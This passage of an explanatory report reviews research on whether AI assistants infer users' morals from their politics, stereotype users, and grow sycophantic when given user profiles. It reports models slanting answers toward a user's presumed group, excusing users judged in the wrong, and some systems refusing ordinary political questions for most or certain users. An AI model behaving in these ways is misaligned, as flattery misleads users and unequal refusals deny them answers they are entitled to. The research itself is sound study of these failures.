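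A correlation of 0.39 is respectable by the standards of psychology, but it is of little use for predicting any one person's score. With a correlation of r = 0.4, for example, ideology explains r² = 16 percent of the variance in the moral score. Scores among people with the same ideology are still √(1 − r²) = 92 percent as spread out as scores in the whole population, so knowing someone's politics narrows the range of likely scores by only 8 percent.

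To find out how often a guess from ideology puts someone on the correct side of the median, put both scores on a standard scale and write the moral score as

y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·e

where x is ideology and e is everything else that affects the score, independent of x. If x and e follow bell curves, people plotted by x and e spread out evenly in all directions from the centre. Those above the median on both x and y fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Those below the median on both fill the wedge opposite. Together, the two wedges contain a share of

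1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of all people. For r = 0.4 this is 63 percent, where a coin toss would get 50. The table repeats the calculation with the correlations from Castilla-Estévez, ignoring the minus signs, since a negative correlation simply means guessing the other way round.

| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Variance explained | Spread that remains | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
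| Care | −0.15 | 2% | 99% | 55% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% | 97% | 58% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% | 96% | 59% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% | 92% | 63% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% | 93% | 62% |

A guess from ideology is therefore hardly better than chance for care, and even for authority it is wrong more than a third of the time. Ideology is more informative about people far from the centre, but the guess is still often wrong. Among people one standard deviation more conservative than average, about a third score below average on authority, and at two standard deviations, one in five do.

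An assistant usually has to guess the user's ideology too, which adds more errors. Suppose it identifies the user's side of politics correctly 80 percent of the time, as GPT-4o did for party with Reddit users, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's morals. It will then be right about authority in 0.80 × 0.63 + 0.20 × 0.37 = 58 percent of cases, and about care in 53 percent. Inferring morals from ideology would work somewhat better for committed partisans, because they are further from the centre than most people.

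Under the same assumptions, the chance that ranking people by ideology places a high scorer above a low scorer is 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(r/√2). This can be compared with the browsing-data results of Kalimeri and colleagues, which are on the same scale.

| Foundation | Ranked correctly from self-reported ideology (calculated) | Ranked correctly from browsing or phone use (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 57% | 62% |
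| Fairness | 61% | 58% |
| Loyalty | 63% | 63% |
| Authority | 68% | 66% |
| Purity | 67% | 67% |

For four of the five foundations, a month of someone's digital activity predicted their score about as well as one question about their politics would have. The two columns come from different populations, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. But the similarity may not be a coincidence. Much of the apparent inference about morals may be inference about politics, because the most informative websites were largely political. Visits to Fox News were associated with high purity scores, and visits to the Huffington Post with low authority scores.

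Care is the exception, possibly because of gender. In *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* (2021), Young reports that Kivikangas and colleagues found that conservative women were about as concerned with care as liberal women, and that the overall link between conservatism and lower care scores came from men. Browsing data predicted gender very well, so the classifier could distinguish conservative men from conservative women, which a question about politics could not do.

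Some of the published correlations may also be too high. Young notes that effects were about twice as large in samples from YourMorals, a website where people choose to fill in moral questionnaires, as in independent samples. The site's visitors tend to be unusually interested in the subject and to hold stronger views than average. Castilla-Estévez included YourMorals data too, so the percentages above may make the shortcut look slightly more accurate than it is.

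### Limits of any inferred profile

Part of the error comes from the questionnaires. In the sample that Kalimeri and colleagues recruited, Cronbach's alpha for the five foundations was between 0.73 and 0.82, a little better than in the Norwegian survey. A measured score can correlate with the concern behind it at no more than the square root of alpha, which is 0.85 for authority. Even a perfect measure of how much each person cared about authority would put people on the same side of the median as the questionnaire only 83 percent of the time. But measurement error is not the main reason ideology predicts so poorly, since correcting for it raises the authority correlation only from 0.39 to 0.45, and the share of correct guesses from 63 to 65 percent.

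People also express their moral concerns differently in different situations. Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that people express them subtly in daily life and strongly only on particular occasions, which a month of data may miss. An assistant also has evidence only from the parts of life for which people use it. A manager who uses it at work to write up staff complaints will seem preoccupied with fair procedure, and her conversations may contain no evidence of her loyalty to her brothers.

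An inferred moral profile can become inaccurate over time because the person changes or because the cues do. *PRISM-X* found stable preferences, but they concerned how an AI should behave, not the participants' moral values. The experiment with deliberately one-sided models found that moral judgement can change quickly, so an assistant may alter the profile it is trying to measure. The cues may change faster than the people. Lee and colleagues collected their Reddit data in 2024, when Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to write about electric cars. A model that learned this association will keep applying it after it stops being true.

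Ideology also has distinct economic and social dimensions. *Economic Attitudes, Social Attitudes and Their Psychological Underpinnings* (Lönnqvist and Kivikangas, 2019) found a correlation of only 0.41 between right-wing economic views and social conservatism among 9,515 candidates in Finland's 2017 local elections. The binding foundations, which include purity, are associated mainly with social conservatism. If a user complains about taxes, an assistant may be right to infer that he is economically right-wing, but this is weak evidence of whether he cares about purity.

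The link between politics and morals also varies between populations. Young reports that among Black Americans, conservatism was only very weakly associated with purity and authority. Castilla-Estévez found that the links with fairness and authority were stronger in countries with more individualist or egalitarian values, and that the link with purity was weaker in more traditional ones. Culture explained only part of the variation, and much of it came from the make-up of the samples and the choice of questionnaire. By the usual approximation, the variation he found implies that the correlation between conservatism and authority would fall between about 0.1 and 0.6 in 95 percent of comparable samples. For care, the range is about −0.4 to +0.1, so in some populations conservatives value care slightly more than liberals do. An assistant that applied the American pattern there would be wrong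 more often than if it guessed at random.

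## Do assistants stereotype users by their demographics or ideology?

Ideology is a weak guide to any one person's moral values, but a language model may still rely on it. A model stereotypes a user when it places them in a group and then assumes they share that group's typical views. Experiments have studied both steps, but they measure demographic assumptions and political slant. None of the three main experiments estimated a moral profile, so they provide evidence of how models stereotype users but only indirect evidence about moral advice.

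### Placing the user in a group

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) guess a user's age, gender, race or social class from stereotypes. They built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a scripted user opens with an introduction, then sends six more messages asking for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mention only neutral things, such as bread or watching movies. Others mention things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup (Asian) or beer (male).

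To find out what the models assumed about users, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations which group the model has assigned to the user. When users did not state their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian things, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent when the topics were neutral. On Llama, the figure was 24.6 percent, compared with zero for neutral topics.

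The models' answers rarely revealed these assumptions, so asking an assistant what it assumes about you is a poor way to find out. When users asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers. But after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture".

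Telling the model who you are helps, but it can still infer a different identity from stereotypes. In some conversations, users stated one identity and then mentioned things stereotypically associated with another, such as a man asking about clothing design. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma indicated the stereotyped group more often (56 to 74 percent) than the stated one (24 to 39 percent). Llama was more reliable, but its probe still indicated the wrong gender up to 39 percent of the time.

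These figures may overstate the practical problem, because a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Only Gemma's answers consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points. The probes are also noisy. On Gemma and Llama, they drifted towards classifying users as children even when the topics were neutral. All three models are small and date from 2024, and the stereotypes are mostly American.

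Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the assumptions by steering the model. Steering towards the user's stated identity worked well. When the user had stated none, they steered towards "no information", and the answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Replacing an assumption with a fact from the user seems easier than making a model assume nothing.

The same thing could happen with politics, and then with morals. An assistant might build a moral profile from a user's taste in cars by guessing the user's party from a mention of Tesla and then inferring respect for authority from the party.

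### Slanting the answer towards the group

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does with information about the user's group. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response. American crowd workers' labels of the two responses matched the model's for 93.5 percent of the dilemmas. GPT-4.1 also wrote a short news item for each dilemma, with evidence for both sides. In one news item, stricter air quality standards lead to a 22 percent rise in new renewable energy investments but raise factories' compliance costs by 12 percent.

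The researchers asked the model under test for its opinion of the news item in at most 200 words, and varied what else they gave it.

| | No stated opinion | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **No identity cue** | News item only (the baseline) | News item, plus a first-person argument for one side |
| **Identity cue** | News item, plus a description of the user's political type | News item, description and argument |

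The political types came from the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. Three judge models scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The researchers then subtracted the baseline score, so a shift of +5 means the extra information moved the answer five points to the right.

All 13 models shifted towards the user's political type when they had only the description. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted furthest, by up to 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left. Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied least, with 4.0 and 4.6 points between their furthest shifts left and right.

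Models that followed identity cues tended to resist stated opinions. Fu and colleagues measured susceptibility as the gap between how far a cue pulls a model to the right and how far it pulls it to the left. For identity cues, the gap was 15.8 for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3. For stated opinions, it was −5.2 for Kimi, which means Kimi moved away from whatever the user argued, and 10.3 for Llama. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Kimi would therefore score well on a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions, and the test would not detect its response to identity.

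Part of this pattern may come from where the information was placed. The researchers put the description of the user in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and the opinion in the user's message, and models may differ in how much weight they give to each. When Fu and colleagues swapped the positions for one identity-sensitive and one opinion-sensitive model, using 30 items each, both effects remained significant. Position therefore does not fully explain the results for those two models, but it could still have influenced the ranking of all 13.

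Some models followed the identity cue even when the user was supposed to be arguing the opposite position. When a user described as a Committed Conservative gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 shifted 6.9 points to the right and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted 6.8. Taken at face value, this is stereotyping, because the models gave more weight to what is typical of the user's group than to what the user said.

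However, there is some doubt about this result because some of the opinions may not argue for the side they were meant to. GPT-4.1 wrote them in the voice of each political type. One published example is meant to be a right-leaning opinion on parental leave from a member of the Outsider Left, but it ends by calling for a right to paid leave. GPT-4.1 seems to have followed the stereotype itself. Fu and colleagues report that people checked the texts for factual accuracy and fit with the political type, but they don't report a check of which side each text argues for, so it is unclear how many of the conflicts were real. The judge models also agreed with each other less when both cues were present.

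### Why identity-driven slant is harder to notice

The judge models also flagged particular ways in which an answer favoured one side. Two of these flags are especially informative.

| What the model received | Treats one side as the only defensible one | Leaves out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| News item only | 18% | 9% |
| Identity cue | 30% | 20% |
| Stated opinion | 38% | 28% |
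| Both | 49% | 39% |

An identity cue raised both rates about 60 percent as much as a stated opinion did. When the assistant had only an identity cue, seven in ten answers still treated both sides as defensible, and eight in ten still gave both sides' facts. A reader checking for missing facts would therefore often not notice that an answer had moved several points towards the user's group.

The slant is also harder to spot for users who have only filled in a profile, because they have given no opinion to compare the reply with and cannot see the answer that a user with a different profile would have received. Someone who has just argued for lower taxes, by contrast, can recognize that argument in the reply. But Fu and colleagues did not ask any users what they noticed. The flags also rose clearly above the baseline, so a careful reader might catch some of the slant.

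How often this happens in ordinary use is uncertain, because each identity cue was a paragraph that included the group's typical views, rather than just a party label. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives, for example, mentions their support for Donald Trump and preference for military strength over diplomacy. The system prompt also told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which could easily lead a model to tailor its answer. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh supplied only demographics, including party, the answers hardly changed. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that a bare label has less influence than a description that spells out the stereotype.

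The scores are approximate. Two of the three judge models were among the 13 under test, and on a sample of 100 answers the judges' average scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63. The user types are American and date from 2021, so they may not fit today's electorate or other countries. Each test consisted of a single reply. Fu and colleagues expect stronger effects in longer conversations, where a model can give way gradually, although users would also have more chances to correct a wrong impression.

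### Whom deployed assistants answer

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems from six developers in 7,500 scripted conversations that were closer to ordinary use. The users revealed their leanings by stating opinions during small talk, without naming a party or group. They then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza.

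Most audits of political bias score a refusal as a neutral answer or leave it out. Timoneda treated refusals as a separate result, and counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing a view. Two judge models scored the remaining answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Refused overall | Answered strongly conservative users | Answered strongly liberal users | Average position given to strong conservatives and strong liberals |
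|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 76% | 90% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 35% | 5% | No clear difference |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 14% | 24% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 16% | 26% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9% | 31% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted its position towards the user's side, though it agreed with strong liberals and only offered strong conservatives a compromise. Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude's average position was moderate, but it answered strong conservatives seven times as often as strong liberals. Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral answered few users and shifted towards the views of those they did answer, so their average positions are based on a small number of answers that may be unrepresentative.

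How the systems treated users also depended on the topic. All six adapted to the user's taste in pizza, so an inability to adapt does not explain their restraint on abortion. None softened its condemnation of Nazism for a user who sympathized with it. On climate change, four systems gave almost the same answer to everyone, but Grok played down the problem for sceptics and Gemma refused to answer them about half the time.

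Most of these differences are responses to an opinion the user had stated on the topic of the question. Agreeing too readily with such opinions is different from stereotyping. A test for stereotyping has to measure whether an assistant applies its impression of the user to a subject the user has not mentioned.

Timoneda tested this spill-over in the abortion conversations. After the questions about abortion, the user asked the system to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal, and then asked whether people should have free access to guns, a topic the user had not mentioned before. Many Americans who oppose abortion also support gun rights, but plenty of people hold only one of these views. A Catholic who opposes abortion because they believe all life is sacred may want strict gun laws for the same reason.

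Only Grok's answers on guns varied with the user's view of abortion. On a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.08 for users strongly opposed to abortion rights, 4.46 for users strongly in favour, and close to 5 for everyone else. The relationship was not statistically significant under one of the two judge models alone, because that judge gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score. Counting the bare answers avoids this problem. Grok replied "Yes" to free access to guns in 16 of 46 answers to users strongly opposed to abortion, and in none of 119 answers to users who supported abortion rights.

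The effect was therefore one-sided and concentrated in one group of users. The test also made spill-over more likely, since the system had just scored the user's politics numerically. Among the other five systems, GPT-5.5 showed a tiny difference in the opposite direction and three showed no relationship. Gemma refused every question about guns. Claude refused 84 percent of them, so it gave too few answers to rule out a small effect.

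This result is more reassuring than the shifts Fu and colleagues found in all 13 models, and the studies' different designs probably explain much of the difference. A user's arguments about abortion give a model far less information than a paragraph about the habits and opinions of Faith and Flag Conservatives. The systems did recognize the users' general ideology, since they placed the users in the right order on the scale, but most didn't act on that inference.

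How an assistant answers users of different ideologies can change with an update. Timoneda had archived conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, its answers to strong liberals averaged 9.24. Grok 4.3's averaged 4.41 in July, scored by the same single judge. Both versions gave strong conservatives answers near the restrictive end. If refusals count as neutral, the two versions' overall averages are nearly the same, at 5.10 and 4.72.

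### Exaggerated moral differences

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 2,212 Americans to fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Participants correctly guessed the direction of the moral differences between liberals and conservatives, but people across the political spectrum exaggerated the size of those differences, for their own side as well as the other. Liberals were the least accurate about both groups.

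Language models learn from text written by people who hold these stereotypes, so they could easily pick up the exaggeration. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, found that models often exaggerated the positions of American parties more than human survey respondents did. It is reasonable to expect the same for moral concerns, but this finding doesn't establish it.

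The shifts that Fu and colleagues measured also don't show whether assistants stereotype users. Some of Pew's groups hold views far from the centre, so even a shift of 9 points on a 20-point scale may not be a caricature. To tell whether it is exaggerated, researchers would need to score what members of each group believe about the same 450 dilemmas.

Exaggerating a group difference can cancel the benefit of using the group's average. Suppose the average user scores 16 on authority and the average conservative scores 18 (invented numbers). For a conservative user, an assistant that ignores politics would guess 16, one with an accurate stereotype would guess 18, and one that doubles the difference would guess 20. The average conservative is as far from 20 as from 16, so the exaggerated guess is no better than ignoring politics.

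More generally, let d be the true distance between the group's average and everyone's average, s the spread of scores within the group, and k the factor by which the stereotype exaggerates d. The average squared error of the guess for members of the group is

s² + (k − 1)²d²

while ignoring the group gives s² + d². The stereotype reduces the error only if k is between 0 and 2. Beyond a doubling, the assistant would do better to know nothing about the user's politics. Even an accurate stereotype gains little, because for moral foundations s is much larger than d.

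### Can group averages justify a guess?

One argument for using group averages is that they are informative. Doctors consider a patient's age before test results arrive without being accused of prejudice. Fu and colleagues similarly distinguish statistical inference from harmful prejudice, and accept that predicting a group's stance can be statistically valid. Refusing to guess isn't neutral either, because default models tend to favour care and fairness. A user who puts loyalty and authority first may get a worse answer from an assistant that ignores all signs of their politics than from one that makes a cautious guess.

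This defence has some force when the alternative is a default that fits the user badly. But it justifies only a small adjustment, because ideology reveals little about one person. The assistant will also misjudge some people consistently. For example, if it assumes conservatives care less about suffering, it will be wrong about conservative women, because that difference comes from men. A user whose assistant has the wrong profile gets the same error in every conversation, whereas a pollster's errors about individuals can cancel out across a sample.

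An assistant also has less need for indirect evidence than a doctor does, because most users can report what matters to them, while patients often can't report the state of their own arteries. Participants in *PRISM-X* found it more acceptable for an assistant to ask for their preferences than to infer them. An assistant that could have asked therefore has less excuse than a doctor for relying on a group average.

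Even an accurate guess may be disrespectful. People usually think they arrived at their moral views themselves, often by disagreeing with the family, church or party they came from. A conservative who has spent years arguing for prison reform within her party has reason to object if an assistant treats her as a typical conservative, even if its advice is good. One could reply that friends and strangers make such guesses all the time, and we mostly forgive them if they change their minds when we correct them.

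That reply works for an assistant that treats its guess as provisional, but not for one that trusts its assumptions about a group over what the user says. Gemma did this internally with some users' stated gender or race, and Kimi K2.5 may have done it with a conservative's left-leaning opinion. The reply is also weaker when the user can't see the guess.

Assistants can also serve some groups worse than others, which is a problem even when the model has placed the user in the right group. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave longer and more detailed answers to users they took to be men than to women, and in which recommendations of neighbourhoods and colleges fitted Black users' actual lives less well than white users'. The statistical defence doesn't justify this, because a group average may support a belief about what a user values but gives no reason to answer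 that user less thoroughly.

Political differences in service are harder to judge. A climate sceptic whom Gemma refuses to answer is clearly worse off, because they miss an accurate explanation that other users get and that they could use. It is less clear who is worse off when Claude answers strong conservatives on abortion and refuses nearly everyone else, since some users want a direct opinion and others would rather see both sides and decide for themselves. But the user's politics determine which response they get, and they have no chance to choose.

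## Does knowing a user's values make an assistant agree too readily?

Even an accurate profile can lead to sycophancy, because an assistant that can predict what a user values can also predict what the user would like to hear. Agreement can be appropriate, but respect for a user's values is hard to tell apart from sycophancy in a single answer, so it helps to compare several.

### Swapping the profile

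The simplest test is to ask the same question and change only the profile. In the case of the friend at work, the assistant would answer once with a profile high in fairness, once with a profile high in loyalty, and once with no profile. The tester then checks whether the answers differ in their wording, the considerations they put first, their recommendation or their statements of fact.

The assistant passes if only the wording and the order of considerations change, and fails if its factual claims change. A change in the recommendation is harder to judge, because different values can justify different advice.

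A second swap, useful for testing the recommendation, keeps the loyalty profile the same and changes what the user seems to want. In one version she writes that she has already drafted an email to the personnel department, and in the other that she can't bear to get her friend into trouble. An assistant that takes loyalty seriously should give roughly the same advice both times. But a high loyalty score is vague enough to support either answer, so a sycophantic assistant will tell her in the first version that loyalty to her colleagues requires her to send the email, and in the second that loyalty to her friend requires her to keep quiet.

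Assistants also give different answers to the same question across runs, so a single pair of answers proves little. Suppose an assistant recommends reporting the friend in 60 percent of its answers to the fairness profile and 40 percent of its answers to the loyalty profile. With 20 answers for each, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 30 points. About 200 answers for each profile would reduce the margin to 10 points.

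An assistant that tells every user they are right will pass the test, because its answers don't depend on the profile. To catch this, a tester also has to compare the answers with an outside standard, such as the known facts or the judgement of people with no stake in the matter.

None of the experiments described here runs the whole test with moral profiles, but several run parts of it with other kinds of personal information. For example, Fu and colleagues swapped descriptions of political groups and found that the slant of the answers changed.

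### Why a profile can encourage agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is the way assistants are trained. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict people's choices. They then train the assistant to give answers that this second model scores highly. If people prefer agreement even slightly, the assistant will learn to agree.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and notes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

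How strongly people prefer agreeable answers is less clear than this explanation suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade pairs of answers from three public collections of human choices. They recorded whether the answer people preferred in each pair was more or less agreeable than the other. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points. A positive number means that people tended to prefer the more agreeable answer.

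| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, and correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement involved claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people teach models to flatter them.

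The results for moral claims are less reassuring, though. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral claims than for correct factual ones. In Community Alignment, paid annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims. People may be more willing to reward agreement when their own conduct is being discussed, but the two datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. In addition, a language model decided which moral claims were invalid.

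Training can also make an assistant agree too readily when developers use language models instead of people to score its answers. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for kind-sounding values, the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately towards each of 20 such values and towards its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of answers, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained towards the opposites. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to produce this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

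*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) argues that a profile helps a model predict which answer a given user will reward. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the people who ask about a cheating friend want permission to keep quiet and half want permission to report her. Without a profile, an answer that takes a side will please 50 percent of them and a balanced answer will satisfy 60 percent, so a model trained to win approval will give the balanced answer. With a profile that predicts the user's wish correctly 80 percent of the time, taking the predicted side wins approval in 80 percent of cases, so the model does better by taking sides. In this example, the same is true of any profile that is right more than 60 percent of the time.

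Training on preferences could plausibly make assistants agree too readily, but the experiments on profiles don't show that it does, because they measure only what finished models do.

### Memory profiles from two weeks of real use

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models became more agreeable when given real conversations as input. The conversations came from 38 students at American colleges, who sent their ordinary questions to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for about two weeks, averaging about 90 questions each.

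The test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose ten posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong and rewrote them so that any student might have asked them, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" A model's answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. This standard is lenient, since even mild criticism was enough to avoid the label. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time.

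Each model answered with no information about the user, with the user's full conversation history, and with a memory profile drawn from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
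| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short summary of the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. Gemini went from being the least sycophantic model to excusing the user in roughly three quarters of its answers.

Part of the agreement may come from the prompt, which paired the memory profile with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results are consistent with that. Participants had rated how accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini described their personalities, and more accurate descriptions were not associated with more agreement. Three models also became more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points, when they received a long stretch of unrelated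 conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of the agreement doesn't come from knowing the user.

GPT 5.1's results show that the effect isn't inevitable, although its 41 percent without context leaves plenty of room for improvement. The study used its own simple memory system because those in commercial products could not be tested, so GPT 5.1 might behave differently inside ChatGPT.

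A deeper problem is that the experiment uses the forum's verdict as its standard of right and wrong, and that verdict expresses the morality of the people who vote there. A user with different values could disagree sincerely and for good reasons. An assistant that took their side might be respecting those values, but the experiment would count that as sycophancy. Researchers could separate the two cases by swapping profiles, because an assistant that respects values should excuse the same conduct under some profiles and criticize it under others. Jain and colleagues found no significant difference between liberals and non-liberals, which looks more like general leniency than respect for particular values, although 38 people are too few to be sure.

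### When models mirror political views

The second half of the experiment gave a different result. For each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained one policy the American government could adopt, with and without the participant's conversation history. Participants rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation came to their views, without knowing which explanations were written with their history.

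On average, the history made no significant difference, but the result depended on whether the model could work out the participant's politics. The researchers asked each model to describe the participant's political views, and participants scored the description from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy went with an explanation 0.20 points closer to the participant's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess therefore went with an explanation 0.40 points closer for Claude and 0.24 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini.

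A model must identify a user's view before it can mirror it, but it can excuse almost anyone without knowing anything about them. Participants judged the description at least somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45 percent for Claude. Moral values are harder to infer, so mirroring them may be weaker or inaccurate. For example, a model that mistakes a user for a traditionalist would offer arguments that appeal to traditionalists rather than to that user.

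Whether this mirroring counts as sycophancy is debatable. The model could have answered the question with any of many policies, and choosing one the user might like does not misrepresent anything. It would be worse if the model also left out the policy's drawbacks, but the ratings did not measure whether it did.

### Agreeing with claims that deserve correction

In the third part of their work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid some of these ambiguities by testing whether a model endorses claims that an honest adviser would question. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 fictional users. Each message contained a claim about facts, morals, the user's own abilities or work, or the nature of AI, and each claim was annotated for how well supported it was. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. A model graded the answers, and it agreed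 with human judgements about 92 percent of the time on two sets of examples.

One example used to define the standard is a moral case. A tenant's daughter fell ill after the landlord ignored black mould, and the tenant plans to open several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A sycophantic assistant treats the plan as sharing what happened. A better one takes the anger seriously and respects what the tenant cares about, but distinguishes one honest review from a campaign of fake ones and resists the plan.

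Fourteen models answered every message under 13 conditions. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22 to about 29 percent. It rose in all 14 models, though by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The rise was the same for medium-stakes messages as for high-stakes ones, where agreement could do serious harm.

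The researchers also ran a test close to the profile swap, giving the models the same message with the profile of a different user, chosen to be as unlike the first as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. Agreement barely changed from the baseline (+0.35 points, within the margin of error). The models were therefore more likely to agree with a false claim when the profile fitted the person making it, which is a failure by the standard of the swap test.

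The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers wrote each message to suit a particular user. With the wrong profile, a message may seem out of character, and the model may rely less on the profile as a result. But in ordinary use, people ask questions that fit them, so the matched condition is the realistic one.

Conversation without a profile had a smaller effect. About 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation was someone else's. The same amount of conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. Personal conversation may make correction seem out of place. The profile also had a much smaller effect when a long conversation followed it, adding 3.87 points before a technical conversation and 1.82 points before the user's own conversation.

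These figures probably overstate the effect for real users, whose preferences are less uniform and less obvious than those of fictional ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped or hurt. The most important limitation here is that the method needs a reference for what counts as a warranted claim, so it can't score questions of pure value. It can detect an assistant endorsing fake reviews, but it can't determine whether a user should put a friend before a rule. The profiles described people in general terms, and nobody has repeated the experiment with profiles listing moral foundations or Schwartz values.

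### More sympathy, and sometimes more independence

One large experiment seems to contradict all this. Kelley and Riedl distinguish affective alignment (warmth, sympathy and tact) from epistemic alignment (adopting the user's beliefs). They think good personalization would increase affective alignment without changing epistemic alignment. They tested nine models in several kinds of conversation, with and without a short description of an invented user. The descriptions covered traits such as age, education, intelligence and personality, but not moral values.

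GPT-4o mini judged which answer in each pair had more of a given quality. The table shows how often it picked the personalized answer, so 50 percent means the description made no difference.

| Quality of the answer | Personal advice | Judging a past conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedges or defers | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepts the way the user framed the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
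| Assigns responsibility | – | 50.3% |

Personalized answers were warmer and less direct, both when the model gave advice and when it judged a past conflict. In the advice setting, they were also much more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. For example, if someone asks how to make an oversensitive flatmate toughen up, the model might respond by asking whether the flatmate is really oversensitive. When the model judged a past conflict, personalization didn't change its verdict on who was to blame.

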